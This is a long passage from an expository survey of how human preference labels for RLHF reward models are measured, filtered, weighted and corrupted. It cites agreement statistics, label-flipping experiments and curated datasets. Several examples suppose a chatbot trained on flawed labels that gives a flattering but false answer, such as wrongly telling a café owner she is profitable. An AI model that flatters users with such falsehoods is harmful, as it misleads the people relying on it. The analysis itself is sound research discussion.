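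When the system doesn't have to stay near its starting model, RLHF does worse than Nash learning because it follows the Borda count. Adding that constraint makes the sizes of the gaps between scores matter as well as the scores' order, because the gaps determine how much probability training moves from one output to another. These sizes can be badly wrong, and RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. The distortion has no limit if the developer chooses the two outputs in each pair together instead of drawing them independently.

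These bounds are all worst cases, calculated for the population that suits each method least, and they don't show how common such populations are. If people mostly agree, every method in the table may come close to the best result. In the movie test, Nash learning won slightly fewer comparisons than RLHF, which gives no sign of a practical advantage, although win rates don't measure satisfaction directly. The bounds also assume that one person's 0.5 is comparable with another's, and they leave out errors from generalizing across prompts.

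*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) extends the analysis to guarantees for particular groups. Training separately for every combination of overlapping groups quickly becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no characteristics can split the data into up to 1,024 combinations.

### One answer at a time

A person who asks a chatbot a question usually wants one answer, so a system that preserves several views must still decide how to respond. Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use a calibrated set of reward models. The system can present several views or combine them, follow the reward model that best fits the user's stated preferences, or pick a model at random according to the weights.

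Picking at random seems fine for story ideas but reckless for drug doses. Following the user's preferences is more promising, because the most common disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 were about length and format, and users don't all need answers of the same length. When the prompt itself is ambiguous, the chatbot can ask what the user meant. Current evaluations may discourage this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that an AI judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations of an ambiguous prompt, but 6.94 to those that asked for clarification.

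Sometimes a developer needs a single rule, such as whether a chatbot should explain how to physically discipline a pet. Xu and colleagues compare setting such a rule to a court decision, in which the majority's ruling is binding but the dissenting opinions are also published. The dissents don't change the rule, but they let anyone who reviews it later see how contested it was and why.

### Keeping mistaken views

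Preserving disagreement also preserves errors. Suppose 30% of raters choose the flattering answer about Maria's café because they overlook the loan. A pairwise-calibrated set of reward models must then give 30% of its weight to models that prefer the wrong answer. If the system picks a model at random, three in ten users in her position will be wrongly told they are making a profit. Removing outliers won't help, because a view held by 30% of raters isn't an outlier.

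Xu and colleagues want to preserve legitimate differences of opinion and reduce errors through training, clearer instructions and better interfaces, but they acknowledge that it is hard in practice to tell a difference of opinion from an error. Halpern and colleagues accept that calibration is sometimes the wrong goal. They would often prefer a neutral answer or a refusal on highly contested or sensitive subjects.

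The objection shows that a system's answers shouldn't reproduce every split among raters, but it doesn't rule out recording the splits. Majority voting is also unsafe where errors are common. If 70% of raters miss the loan, the majority label favors the flattering answer and hides that anyone objected.

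## How faithfulness is tested, and what is done with labels that fail

A 70–30 split among raters is worth preserving if 30% of people really want the other answer, but it should be corrected if it arose because raters skimmed. The labels look the same in both cases, so developers need other evidence to tell them apart.

### Agreement statistics

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. It requires only two labels per comparison, but it also counts agreement by chance. Two people who click at random match half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper, the researchers picked the best of four outputs and agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

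Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement, and *p_e* is the agreement we would expect if both raters kept giving each answer as often as they do now but ignored what they were judging. A value of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than luck. With *p_e* at 25%, the OpenAI researchers' 60% comes to 0.47. With only two options, they would have needed about 73% agreement to get the same kappa. (Fleiss' kappa is a version for more than two raters.)

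Krippendorff's alpha also copes with missing labels and graded scales. It compares amounts of disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Alpha is 1 − *D_o*/*D_e*, where *D_o* is the average disagreement between labels on the same item and *D_e* is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. For *PADMÉ* (2026), three people judged 150 pairs. They were unanimous on 51%, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips, and split two to one on the other 49%. In a two-to-one split, two of the three possible pairings of raters disagree, so *D_o* is 0.49 × 2/3, or about 0.325. Labels drawn at random disagree about half the time, so alpha is about 1 − 0.325/0.5 = 0.35.

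Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, can be low when one answer is rare, even if people usually agree. In *PairPref* (2026), two people checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all of them and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. Because the first person accepted everything, the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%, and kappa was 0. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) has a less extreme case, a yes-or-no question that people answered "yes" only 11.8% of the time. Kappa was 0.41, while Gwet's AC1, a statistic that depends less on how common each answer is, was 0.85. Raw agreement, calculated from either figure, was about 88%.

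When one answer is rare, a low kappa means there is little evidence that raters agree on when to give it, not that they were careless. If the rare answer is "harmful", those cases may be the ones the developer cares about. Ordinary comparisons mostly avoid this problem because each side wins about half the time when the order is random.

### How accurate a model could be

Disagreement between raters also limits how well any model can predict their labels, but the limit depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time. If every pair splits raters about 75.5 to 24.5, two raters agree at this rate (0.755² + 0.245² ≈ 0.63), and a model can correctly predict at most about 75.5% of individual labels. If 26% of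 pairs are unanimous and the rest are coin flips, the agreement rate is the same (0.26 + 0.74 × 0.5 = 0.63), but the limit is 63%.

| | Every pair splits 75.5–24.5 | 26% unanimous, the rest coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 63% | 63% |
| Kappa | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Three raters all agree | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| Ten raters all agree | 6% | 26% |
| Best possible accuracy on a single label | 75.5% | 63% |

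A perfect model would always predict the more popular answer. In the first case it would be right 75.5% of the time. In the second it would be right on all the unanimous pairs and half the others, or 63% of the time. For any other mix of pairs with the same agreement, the highest possible accuracy falls between these two extremes. A model with 70% accuracy could therefore still improve in the first case, but in the second a model could reach 70% only by luck on a small test set.

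With two possible answers, a third rater doesn't help to tell the cases apart, because how often all three raters agree follows from how often two agree. Ten raters per comparison would distinguish them easily, but few datasets have that many. Zhang and colleagues describe Community Alignment as the first preference dataset in which several annotators judged the same prompts, although HelpSteer2 and MultiPref also have several raters per item.

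*TripScore* (2025), a paper on AI travel plans, calculates a ceiling by assuming the same error rate on every item. With three possible answers and 71.7% agreement between raters, the ceiling is 83.9%. The paper checks the assumption by predicting how often three raters all agree, and its prediction is close to the observed 59%. This is weak support, because the agreement between pairs of raters nearly determines that number, however the errors are distributed across items. If all the disagreement came from items where raters guess, the ceiling would be only 71.7%.

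The same uncertainty affects claims about how good a reward model is. The best model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of people's clear preferences, and people repeated their own strong preferences 73.9% of the time. By the calculation above, the ceiling could be anywhere from 73.9% to 84.6%. The model may be nearly perfect or may have a good way to go. (The repeat sample was small, so the true range is wider still.)

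### Published figures

OpenAI measured agreement on summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and on answers to users' requests in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared one overall question with separate questions about helpfulness and safety. For *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, students also judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), new people relabeled items from Anthropic's 2022 dataset, and *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) collected labels on 120 pairs of answers.

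| Year | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Summaries (OpenAI) | 72% |
| 2022 | Answers to requests (OpenAI) | 73% |
| 2022 | Chatbot dialogues (Anthropic) | 63%, between researchers and crowdworkers |
| 2023 | Helpfulness and safety | 62% for one overall choice; 69% and 67% when asked separately |
| 2024 | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 70% and 86% |
| 2025 | Anthropic's items, relabeled | Alpha 0.25; 59% match the original labels |
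| 2026 | *PADMÉ*'s 150 pairs | Alpha 0.35 (about 68%) |
| 2026 | Contests between answers, from *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* | 72%, kappa 0.42 |
| 2026 | Chatbot answers, ties allowed | Alpha 0.47 |

The agreement rates up to 2024 are for outputs from models that are now obsolete, but recent rates are no higher. The tasks differ too much to establish a trend, but raters still commonly disagree on about three in ten pairs of chatbot answers.

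Agreement depends heavily on how different the outputs are. In OpenAI's summarization project, agreement between labelers and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to 85% for the best labelers on the easiest. Ties also affect agreement. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, 63% of disagreements were between one person who chose a tie and another who picked a side. When both people picked a side, their kappa was between 0.59 and 0.83.

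Some datasets have much higher agreement, partly because their developers removed some annotations. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the chipmaker Nvidia and its contractor raised agreement on helpfulness, measured by weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Clearer guidelines, reviews and the removal of some raters raised kappa from 0.465 to 0.706, and dropping items with large disagreements raised it to 0.791. In total, the team excluded about half of all annotations.

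The successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, reached an agreement of 0.890 (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three were still far apart. This selection raises agreement even when the labels are random. If five people each flip a coin, at least three must match, so keeping the three that agree most gives perfect agreement. HelpSteer3's labels were not random, and Wang and colleagues credit part of the result to filtering. But 0.890 describes only the labels they kept, so readers can't compare it with an alpha of 0.35 from unfiltered labels.

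Pooling also produces high reliability figures. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares ways of placing advertisements in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its labels into random halves and estimated the pooled preferences in each. The halves matched almost perfectly, with reliability of 0.966 to 0.975. This shows that another sample of similar people would give about the same averages. Individuals may still disagree a great deal, and *LLMAdBench* warns that the reliability figure is not a ceiling on human performance.

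### Testing one rater against themselves

Agreement between raters can't separate carelessness from differences in taste. Repeating items can help, because a rater with unusual but firm preferences will give the same answers again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

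They consider 15 to 20 repeats enough to estimate one person's consistency, but a cutoff based on that many repeats can still exclude people whose labels are useful. Suppose a developer drops everyone who gives the same answer on fewer than 14 of 20 repeated pairs. Someone who answers at random would pass only 6% of the time. But the mild leaners from the earlier example, who repeat 68% of their answers, would fail nearly half the time, even though their labels carry plenty of information.

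Developers can test whether an answer depends on phrasing by rewording the question. Both versions must ask for the same thing. "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" would not work as a pair, because the second also asks about completeness. A developer can show each rater both versions, with a delay between them, or show each version to a different group. The second design is cheaper but reveals only the average effect, because no rater answers both versions. In a small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, 15 people scored two pairs of reworded prompts for harmfulness. The average score moved by 17.7 points out of 100 across the two pairs, but only one of the shifts was statistically significant.

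Reversing the order of the options detects whether raters favor one side. In the earlier example of forced choices, A got 80% of the labels when it was on the left and 40% when it was on the right. The average of 60% is a better estimate of A's support, and the 40-point difference measures the effect of position. When a single rater changes their answer after a reversal, the cause could be the order or inconsistency in the rater's answers, so the developer also needs to repeat some comparisons in the original order to help distinguish the two.

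An easier check is whether the first or second response wins more often across the whole dataset. HelpSteer3 codes preferences from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and the average is −0.003. For the programming questions, the average is −0.128, a small lean toward the first response. With 8,857 pairs, that is about six standard errors from zero, so chance is a poor explanation. Wang and colleagues note that the lean could come from raters favoring the first position or from better models appearing first more often. Individual raters can still have a position bias when the average is near zero, because those who favor the first response can cancel out those who favor the second.

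Cycle tests look for a rater who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Two of the eight possible results for a triple are cycles, so a rater who guesses will produce one 25% of the time. Ten separate triples would catch a guesser 94% of the time. The rater must judge all three pairs in a triple, and many datasets don't allow this. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* arranged six answers in a circle and compared each one only with its neighbors, so no three answers form a complete triple. Raters who rank several outputs at once can't produce a cycle at all. In pooled votes, a cycle isn't evidence of error, since people with orderly rankings can produce one together, as Ana, Bob and Carla did.

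### Comparing scores with preference shares

Calibration tests check the last link, from labels to learned scores. The developer compares the model's predicted share *p̂* with the share *p* of people who prefer A, and averages (*p̂* − *p*)² over many pairs. But nobody knows *p* exactly. If *n* raters judge each pair, the observed share has an average squared error of

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

even when every rater answers faithfully. For *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 5, this is 0.21/5 = 0.042, or a typical error of about 20 percentage points.

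| Raters per pair | Error floor for *p* = 0.7 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 46 points |
| 5 | 0.042 | 20 points |
| 10 | 0.021 | 14 points |
| 100 | 0.0021 | 5 points |

Halpern and colleagues prove that this error adds a constant to the measured result of any set of reward models. With five raters, a perfect prediction of 70% would score 0.042, and a useless prediction of 50% would score 0.082. The difference between the scores is correct, but neither score is the true error. A developer with at least two raters per pair can estimate the constant and subtract it. A majority vote doesn't avoid the problem, since five raters from a population split 70–30 will favor the wrong side 16% of the time.

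When each pair has only one label, developers usually check the model's predictions in groups. Among all pairs where the model predicts about a 70% chance that response A wins, A should win about 70% of the time. A model can pass this test while being wrong on every pair. If people favor A 90–10 on half the pairs and split 50–50 on the other half, a model that always predicts 70% looks perfectly calibrated.

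Good calibration isn't evidence of good labels. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the labels in one training set, and the reward model's calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086. The model trained on the original labels had been overconfident, and the noise pushed its predictions toward 50%.

### Which test detects which failure

The table shows what each test can detect when a developer uses it alone.

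| Test | Data needed | Random clicking | Sensitivity to wording | Favoring one side | Scores that miss the shares | Consistent misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (percentage, kappa, alpha) | Two or more raters per pair | Yes | No | Partly, if order varies | No | No |
| Repeated items | Same rater, same pair, later | Yes | No | No, if order stays the same | No | No |
| Reworded items | Two equivalent wordings | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
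| Reversed order | Same pair, both ways round | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cycle test | Three linked pairs per rater | Partly | No | Partly, if order varies | No | No |
| Calibration | Several raters per pair and a model | No | No | No | Yes | No |

None of these tests detects a consistent misreading of the question, such as always taking "helpful" to mean "informative". If only some raters misread it, agreement falls, but the drop looks the same as one caused by differences in taste.

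To find a misreading, a developer needs outside information about what raters think the question means. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they reach their judgments, or looking for groups of raters who diverge only on particular items. A developer can also write test pairs in which one output is clearly better under the intended meaning but worse under the likely misreading.

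Discussing judgments also helps annotators agree. When OpenAI's researchers discussed their comparisons of summaries, their agreement rose from between 65% and 80% to about 95%. Some of the original disagreement was presumably about what makes a good summary, and some of the change may be one colleague persuading another. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which collected judgments of videos, had annotators repeatedly rate a pilot batch and discuss their conflicts until agreement stabilized. The resulting labels reflect a standard the group negotiated, so they are weaker evidence of what each person would have preferred alone.

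### Dropping raters

The most common response to bad labels is to drop the people who gave them. Many projects include check items with known answers. Qiu and colleagues included pairs of identical texts in their similarity study, and in one round 15 of 16 judgments of these pairs gave the top score. *Reward Lightning* used 5% of its pairs as checks and discarded all data from anyone who failed. If a single failure is enough, people who label more items are more likely to be excluded because they see more checks. Someone who mislabels 2% of items has an 18% chance of failing at least one of 10 checks, and a 64% chance of failing at least one of 50.

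Other projects drop annotators who disagree with the rest. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* removed one of six annotators, whose agreement with the others was 0.49, compared with 0.56 among the others. That annotator may have been careless, but a gap this small is weak evidence of it, since someone in any group of six has to agree least.

This method can go badly wrong. Suppose 70% of raters always prefer the longer answer, 30% always prefer the shorter one, and all of them are sincere. One more rater chooses at random.

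| Rater | Agreement with the others | Repeats own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers long answers | About 70% | 100% |
| Prefers short answers | About 30% | 100% |
| Flips coins | 50% | 50% |

A developer who drops the raters who agree least with the others will remove the entire minority before the one person whose labels are worthless. Checking whether each rater gives the same answer when an item is repeated identifies that person correctly. Agreement is a better test if the developer measures it only on pairs where nearly everyone should agree, such as a working program and one that crashes.

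Removing raters also changes the pooled result. In PluriHarms, where 100 people each scored the same 150 prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of majority harm labels, but the counts in their appendix are smaller. They repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether its score was above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters flipped 17 labels (11.3%) compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two counts, 28 of 150.

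These flips don't show that the filtered labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by how much a person's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, relative to a random selection of prompts. Someone who gives every privacy prompt a 60 therefore counts as consistent, provided they score other themes differently, while someone who distinguishes a harmless privacy question from a dangerous one may count as inconsistent. *PluriHarms* deliberately includes both kinds of question and was designed to have 64% of its prompts near the middle of the harm scale, where changing a few scores can flip a verdict.

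The filter also raises the average harm score, because the raters it removes gave lower scores on average. Those raters may have been less attentive, or more permissive and inclined to judge case by case. If they were more permissive, the filter has removed their opinion from the data. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test how the filter affects trained models, and call this an open question.

In OpenAI's 2020 tests on summaries, leaving out workers with poor agreement did not improve the reward model. Labels that raters had marked as low-confidence were less useful than the others, but including them in training still worked better than leaving them out. In the InstructGPT project, screening did not obviously raise agreement. Labelers who had passed a screening test agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a second group hired without the test agreed 77.3% of the time.

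HelpSteer2 is the main evidence on the other side. A model trained on its heavily filtered labels scored 88.8% on RewardBench, while the same base model scored 66.1% when trained on the first HelpSteer, which had one rater per response. But HelpSteer2 also contained answers from better models, so filtering explains only part of the improvement. Outsiders can rarely investigate further. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis which found that after 2022 major developers almost stopped reporting who their annotators were or how those annotators were trained.

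### Weighting raters by reliability

Instead of dropping raters, a developer can give some of them less influence. The classic method comes from the statisticians Dawid and Skene, who published it in 1979. It estimates the right answers and each rater's reliability together, without any known answers to start from:

1. Take the majority answer on each pair as a provisional truth.
2. Estimate how often each rater matches it.
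3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to the raters who matched more often.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

If a rater is right with probability *a*, their vote in step 3 adds log(*a*/(1 − *a*)) to the log-odds of the answer they chose. Suppose one rater with 90% accuracy picks A, two raters with 60% accuracy pick B, and A and B were equally likely beforehand. The odds for A are 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4, or a probability of 80%, so A is favored even though B has more votes. The full method gives each rater a separate error rate for each true answer, which lets it correct for someone who labels too many things harmful or picks the left-hand answer too often.

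The method needs several raters to label the same pairs, so it doesn't work when each pair has only one label. It also assumes that every pair has a right answer and that raters make mistakes independently. When the five hurried raters all skim and choose the long answer, the method gives all five high accuracy estimates.

Sincere dissent is an even bigger problem. In the example about length, the provisional truth is always the longer answer, so the minority's estimated accuracy is 0%. The weight log(*a*/(1 − *a*)) is negative for anyone below 50%, so the method counts a vote for the short answer as strong evidence for the long one. If the minority disagreed on only half the pairs, their accuracy would be 50% and their votes would have zero weight on every pair.

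Ghafouri and colleagues suggest weighting labels by how self-consistent each rater is, which avoids penalizing unusual views. Training then minimizes a weighted sum of the usual losses, so a label with a weight of 0.5 counts half as much as one with a weight of 1. The strength of a rater's preference may also be a guide. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that in HelpSteer3, stronger judgments from some raters predicted more agreement from a held-out rater. The test covered only cases where the remaining raters agreed on which response was better, in a dataset from which the sharpest disagreements had been removed.

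### Noise-tolerant losses

A developer who can't tell which labels are wrong can still allow for errors during training. If each label flips with probability ε, the share of labels for A will be

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(d) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-d)$$

where *d* is the true score gap. Suppose 74% of labels favor A. An ordinary fit gives a gap of 1.05. If the developer assumes that ε is 10%, the true share must be 80% and the gap 1.39. At 20%, the share becomes 90% and the gap 2.20.

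The result depends on the error rate ε, which can't be estimated from the comparisons alone. It can be estimated by showing raters the same items twice. If raters have fixed preferences and slip independently 10% of the time, they will repeat 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of their answers. But raters with mild preferences also repeat their answers less often, which can be mistaken for error. If 26% of people sincerely prefer B and nobody slipped, correcting for an assumed 10% error rate would wrongly reduce their share to 20%.

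Another approach limits the influence of any one label. Under the usual loss, a label that contradicts a score gap of 3 produces a gradient of 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. If the developer instead minimizes the predicted probability of the answer the rater rejected, the gradient is about 0.05. Labels that strongly contradict what the model has already learned then have little effect on training. This limits the damage from misclicks, but it also makes it harder to correct the model when it is wrong about an unusual request.

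The ordinary loss already tolerates some random error. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of labels, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy across four datasets. However, a model that peaked at 65% accuracy and kept 79% of it would be at 51%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. None of these losses corrects a shared tendency among annotators to pick the longer or more flattering answer.

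### Answers written by AI

A rater can also paste both outputs into a chatbot and submit its choice. The label then records no human judgment, and the usual tests are bad at catching this because a chatbot will generally pass attention checks and give fairly consistent answers.

Agreement may even rise when raters use AI. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used language models to repeat 14 studies in which people had classified texts. On the seven tasks where people agreed least, their average alpha with one another was 0.28, while all but one of the models had an alpha between 0.29 and 0.44 with the people. On the other seven, people averaged 0.61 with one another, and the same models had between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. A developer who drops raters with low agreement could therefore keep the ones who used AI and drop some who didn't.

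AI-written labels can bias preference data as well as add noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, AI judges were substantially more likely than the users themselves to choose answers that used the users' stored information. A dataset with many undetected AI-written labels would therefore overstate how much users like personalization, even though each label would look normal.

Nvidia's HelpSteer3 project let raters search the internet but prohibited language-model tools, and asked for a justification of 10 to 50 words with each choice. Raters can ignore such a ban, but reviewers can check their written reasons for pasted or repetitive text. Writing reasons is also the most tedious part of the job, however, so requiring them may tempt more raters to use a chatbot. Software can flag copying from the page, or a long justification that appears all at once. These methods mainly catch careless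 cheating, since a rater can read the outputs aloud to a chatbot on a phone and type in its answer.

A more promising check would use pairs on which people and chatbots are known to differ, such as the personalized answers. A rater whose choices match the chatbots' on nearly all of these pairs deserves a closer look. Dropping that rater automatically would still be wrong, because some people have the same preferences as a chatbot.

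## What unfaithful labels do to reward models and trained systems

Some bad labels will pass every test, and developers will train on them. The damage depends on how many there are, but even more on whether they tend to err in the same direction.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a user states a false belief. Output A corrects it and output B agrees with it. If raters judged carefully, 60% would choose A, which gives A a lead of 0.41 in the fitted scores. Now suppose 20% of all labels are wrong. If the errors are random, A loses a fifth of its votes and gains a fifth of B's, so it still leads, with 56% of the votes and a margin of 0.24. If the same number of errors all favor B, A's share drops to 40% and it trails by 0.41, so training favors the wrong output.

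With enough data, random errors also preserve the order of any number of outputs. If a fraction ε of labels flips, a share *p* becomes

$$p' = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon$$

When each of *n* outputs is compared with every other, an output's total wins become (1 − 2ε) times the old total, plus ε(*n* − 1). The added amount is the same for every output, so the Borda order stays the same as long as ε is below 50%, and the order of the fitted scores usually does too.

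Flipped labels move a reward model's scores closer together. At a flip rate of 20%, a gap of 3 shrinks to 1.2 and a gap of 1 to 0.57. Smaller gaps weaken the training signal in reinforcement learning, which a developer can partly offset by loosening the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The main problem is that more labels are needed. When raters are almost evenly split, finding the majority takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, where ε is the flip rate. This is 2.8 times as many at 20% and 6.3 times as many at 30%. Collecting more labels does not correct systematic errors.

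### Flipping labels on purpose

In the paper that reported the swapped-choice experiment, Wu also trained reward models on Anthropic's public dataset after flipping 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of its 160,800 training labels. One set used a language model with 86 million parameters, and the other used Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion. Wu tested them all on 8,552 pairs whose labels had not been flipped.

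The margin, the average amount by which a model scores the chosen output above the rejected one, fell quickly as more labels were flipped. Wu estimates that it halves for the smaller model when 16.3% of labels are wrong, and for the larger one at 32.6%. Accuracy, which counts only how often the chosen output scores higher, hardly changed at first. For the smaller model it fell by 0.9 percentage points at a flip rate of 10%, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%. At 50% it had fallen by 17.4 points and was no better than guessing.

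The small drop in accuracy hides a larger change. At a flip rate of 10%, the model reversed its choice on 11% of the test pairs, but nearly as many reversals went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. (Retraining on the original labels would probably reverse some choices too.)

Most of this fits the theory. The share of predictions that were both confident and correct fell from 39% to almost zero at a flip rate of 50%, while confident errors did not increase. The model became unsure instead of learning the opposite preference. But random flips also made the scores depend more on length, an effect the theory leaves out. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 at a flip rate of 30%. Wu writes that a model trained on pure noise orders outputs by length, but the evidence is a rank correlation of 0.39, which leaves most of the order unexplained.

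Wu then flipped 30% of the labels again, this time choosing the pairs by their margin. Flipping labels on the closest pairs nearly destroyed what the models learned. The smaller model reversed 40% of its choices, almost as many as when Wu flipped half of all labels at random. Flipping labels on the clearest pairs reversed only 23% of its choices and preserved most of what was learned. Raters are least consistent on close pairs, so experiments that flip labels uniformly may understate the harm from real errors.

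Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns. That holds when the labels are correct, but a flipped label on a clear pair should produce a larger gradient than a close pair does. It isn't obvious why those flips had so little effect, and the result needs to be replicated on other datasets.

The last experiment tested whether bad labels lead to worse outputs. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest from a growing number of them. Wu then scored the picks with a reward model trained on the unflipped labels. Picks by a model trained on the unflipped labels scored 0.335 points higher than random choices. At a flip rate of 50%, the picks scored no higher than random choices, although the model that picked them gave them higher scores as the number of available answers grew.

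The reward would rise with any scorer, because the highest of 64 scores is usually larger than the highest of 8, even if the scores are random. A rising reward is therefore no evidence that outputs are improving. The lack of any gain at 50% was also inevitable, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information.

The test used an uncorrupted reward model as its reference standard, so the results measure how far the corrupted models depart from that model, not how much less people would like the answers. Wu also did not run reinforcement learning, which might do more damage than picking from a fixed set of answers.

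### How much error reward models tolerate

Other studies sound more reassuring. In the label-flipping tests by Shen and colleagues, accuracy on RewardBench also held up until 30% to 40% of labels were flipped. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which trains reward models on graded feedback, replaced some of the labels with random ones. The average RewardBench score was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random, 75.7% with half and 72.2% with three quarters. Only when every label was random did it fall to 53.2%. (A random label is sometimes right, so the share of wrong labels was lower than these fractions suggest.)

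These results mostly agree with Wu's, since accuracy held up well in all three studies. The studies differ on how reassuring this is. Accuracy may be enough for a developer who only needs to know which of two outputs is better, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gap between them.

The larger problem with the reassuring results is that real errors are rarely spread evenly. *CleanRM* (2026) gives the example of annotators who value emotional validation and so favor a comforting answer over a better one. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the labels on some pairs more likely to flip than others, and found that ordinary DPO's performance dropped rapidly as flips increased. The paper proposes a rival method, which did best in its tests.

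*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset are wrong. If errors at that rate were random, no model could predict more than 61% of held-out labels, yet Wu's smaller model predicted about 67%. Either the estimate is too high, or many of the errors are systematic and the reward model is learning them from patterns in the text.

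### What reward models memorize

A reward model can also learn patterns that have little to do with why people preferred an output. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same small reward model on each of 25 overlapping subsets of PRISM, then did the same with Community Alignment. Each pair was in 20 of the 25 subsets. If the model assigns a label a 95% probability when trained on that pair but only 60% when not, for example, it has memorized a good deal about the pair.

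The model mostly memorized pairs where people had a strong preference. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this wasteful because an ideal model would handle obvious cases with general rules and memorize only difficult ones. But raters often change their answers on close pairs, so memorizing those labels could mean storing noise. For PRISM, the training objective also included the strength of each preference, which may partly explain why the model fitted strong preferences best.

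The shortcuts the reward model learned are more worrying. In PRISM, the best predictor of its performance was which of the 21 chatbots had written the outputs. It had learned to recognize the style of popular chatbots, and did badly on new pairs where someone preferred an unpopular chatbot's answer. In Community Alignment, it was much less accurate on new pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, but the researchers found no difference in their English or in the topics they discussed. Even if their labels are faithful, the reward model still predicts their preferences poorly.

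### What curated labels gain

Developers can respond by improving the labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (*Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million.

People first checked a small set of pairs under a strict protocol, using search engines to verify facts and language models to run code. Language models then labeled similar pairs, with the human-checked ones as examples. The team repeated this eight times. In each round they trained a reward model, found the human-checked pairs it got wrong, and looked for more pairs like those. About a million pairs went through this stage. Reward models and language models alone checked the remaining tens of millions.

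The resulting reward models used the plain Bradley-Terry loss and beat much larger ones. A 3-billion-parameter version averaged 77.1% on seven benchmarks, compared with 69.1% for the team's previous 8-billion-parameter model from the same family and 73.8% for the best earlier open model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters. Not all of the gain comes from cleaner labels, because the new dataset was also far larger than the team's previous one. Liu and colleagues varied data quality and scale and report that both mattered. They also compared several reward models built on one 27-billion-parameter base, and the versions with modified loss functions did no better than the original.

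Training on a smaller, selected dataset can also help. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked five public DPO datasets against an independent reward model. In four of them, its preferences matched only 70% to 80% of the labels. They combined the best parts of all five into a dataset 30% smaller than the strongest single one, and models trained on it did better on key benchmarks. Many of those benchmarks test math, coding and factual knowledge, so the gains are weak evidence of how well the labels represent anyone's preferences.

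*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) tried reversing suspect labels instead of dropping them. The 20% of pairs with the lowest measured preference strength were hurting the reward model, and reversing their labels improved it. This looks like the opposite of Wu's result for close pairs, perhaps because most of the labels Wu corrupted were right, while most of the labels reversed here were wrong.

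All these methods treat a model's disagreement with a label as a sign that the label is bad, so they can remove sincere minority opinions, just as dropping dissenting raters can. That loss would appear as an improvement on a benchmark built from majority labels.

### An error introduced after collection

Errors can also enter the data after the judgments have been made. This happened in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset in which GPT-4 graded the answers. The team behind Notus, a chat model trained on a revised version of the data, sorted the examples by score and noticed poor answers near the top, according to the model's documentation, posted by dvilasuero. The written critiques of these answers were highly negative, but the stored scores were very high, usually the maximum of 10. The team narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples. The same kind of error could occur in human ratings.

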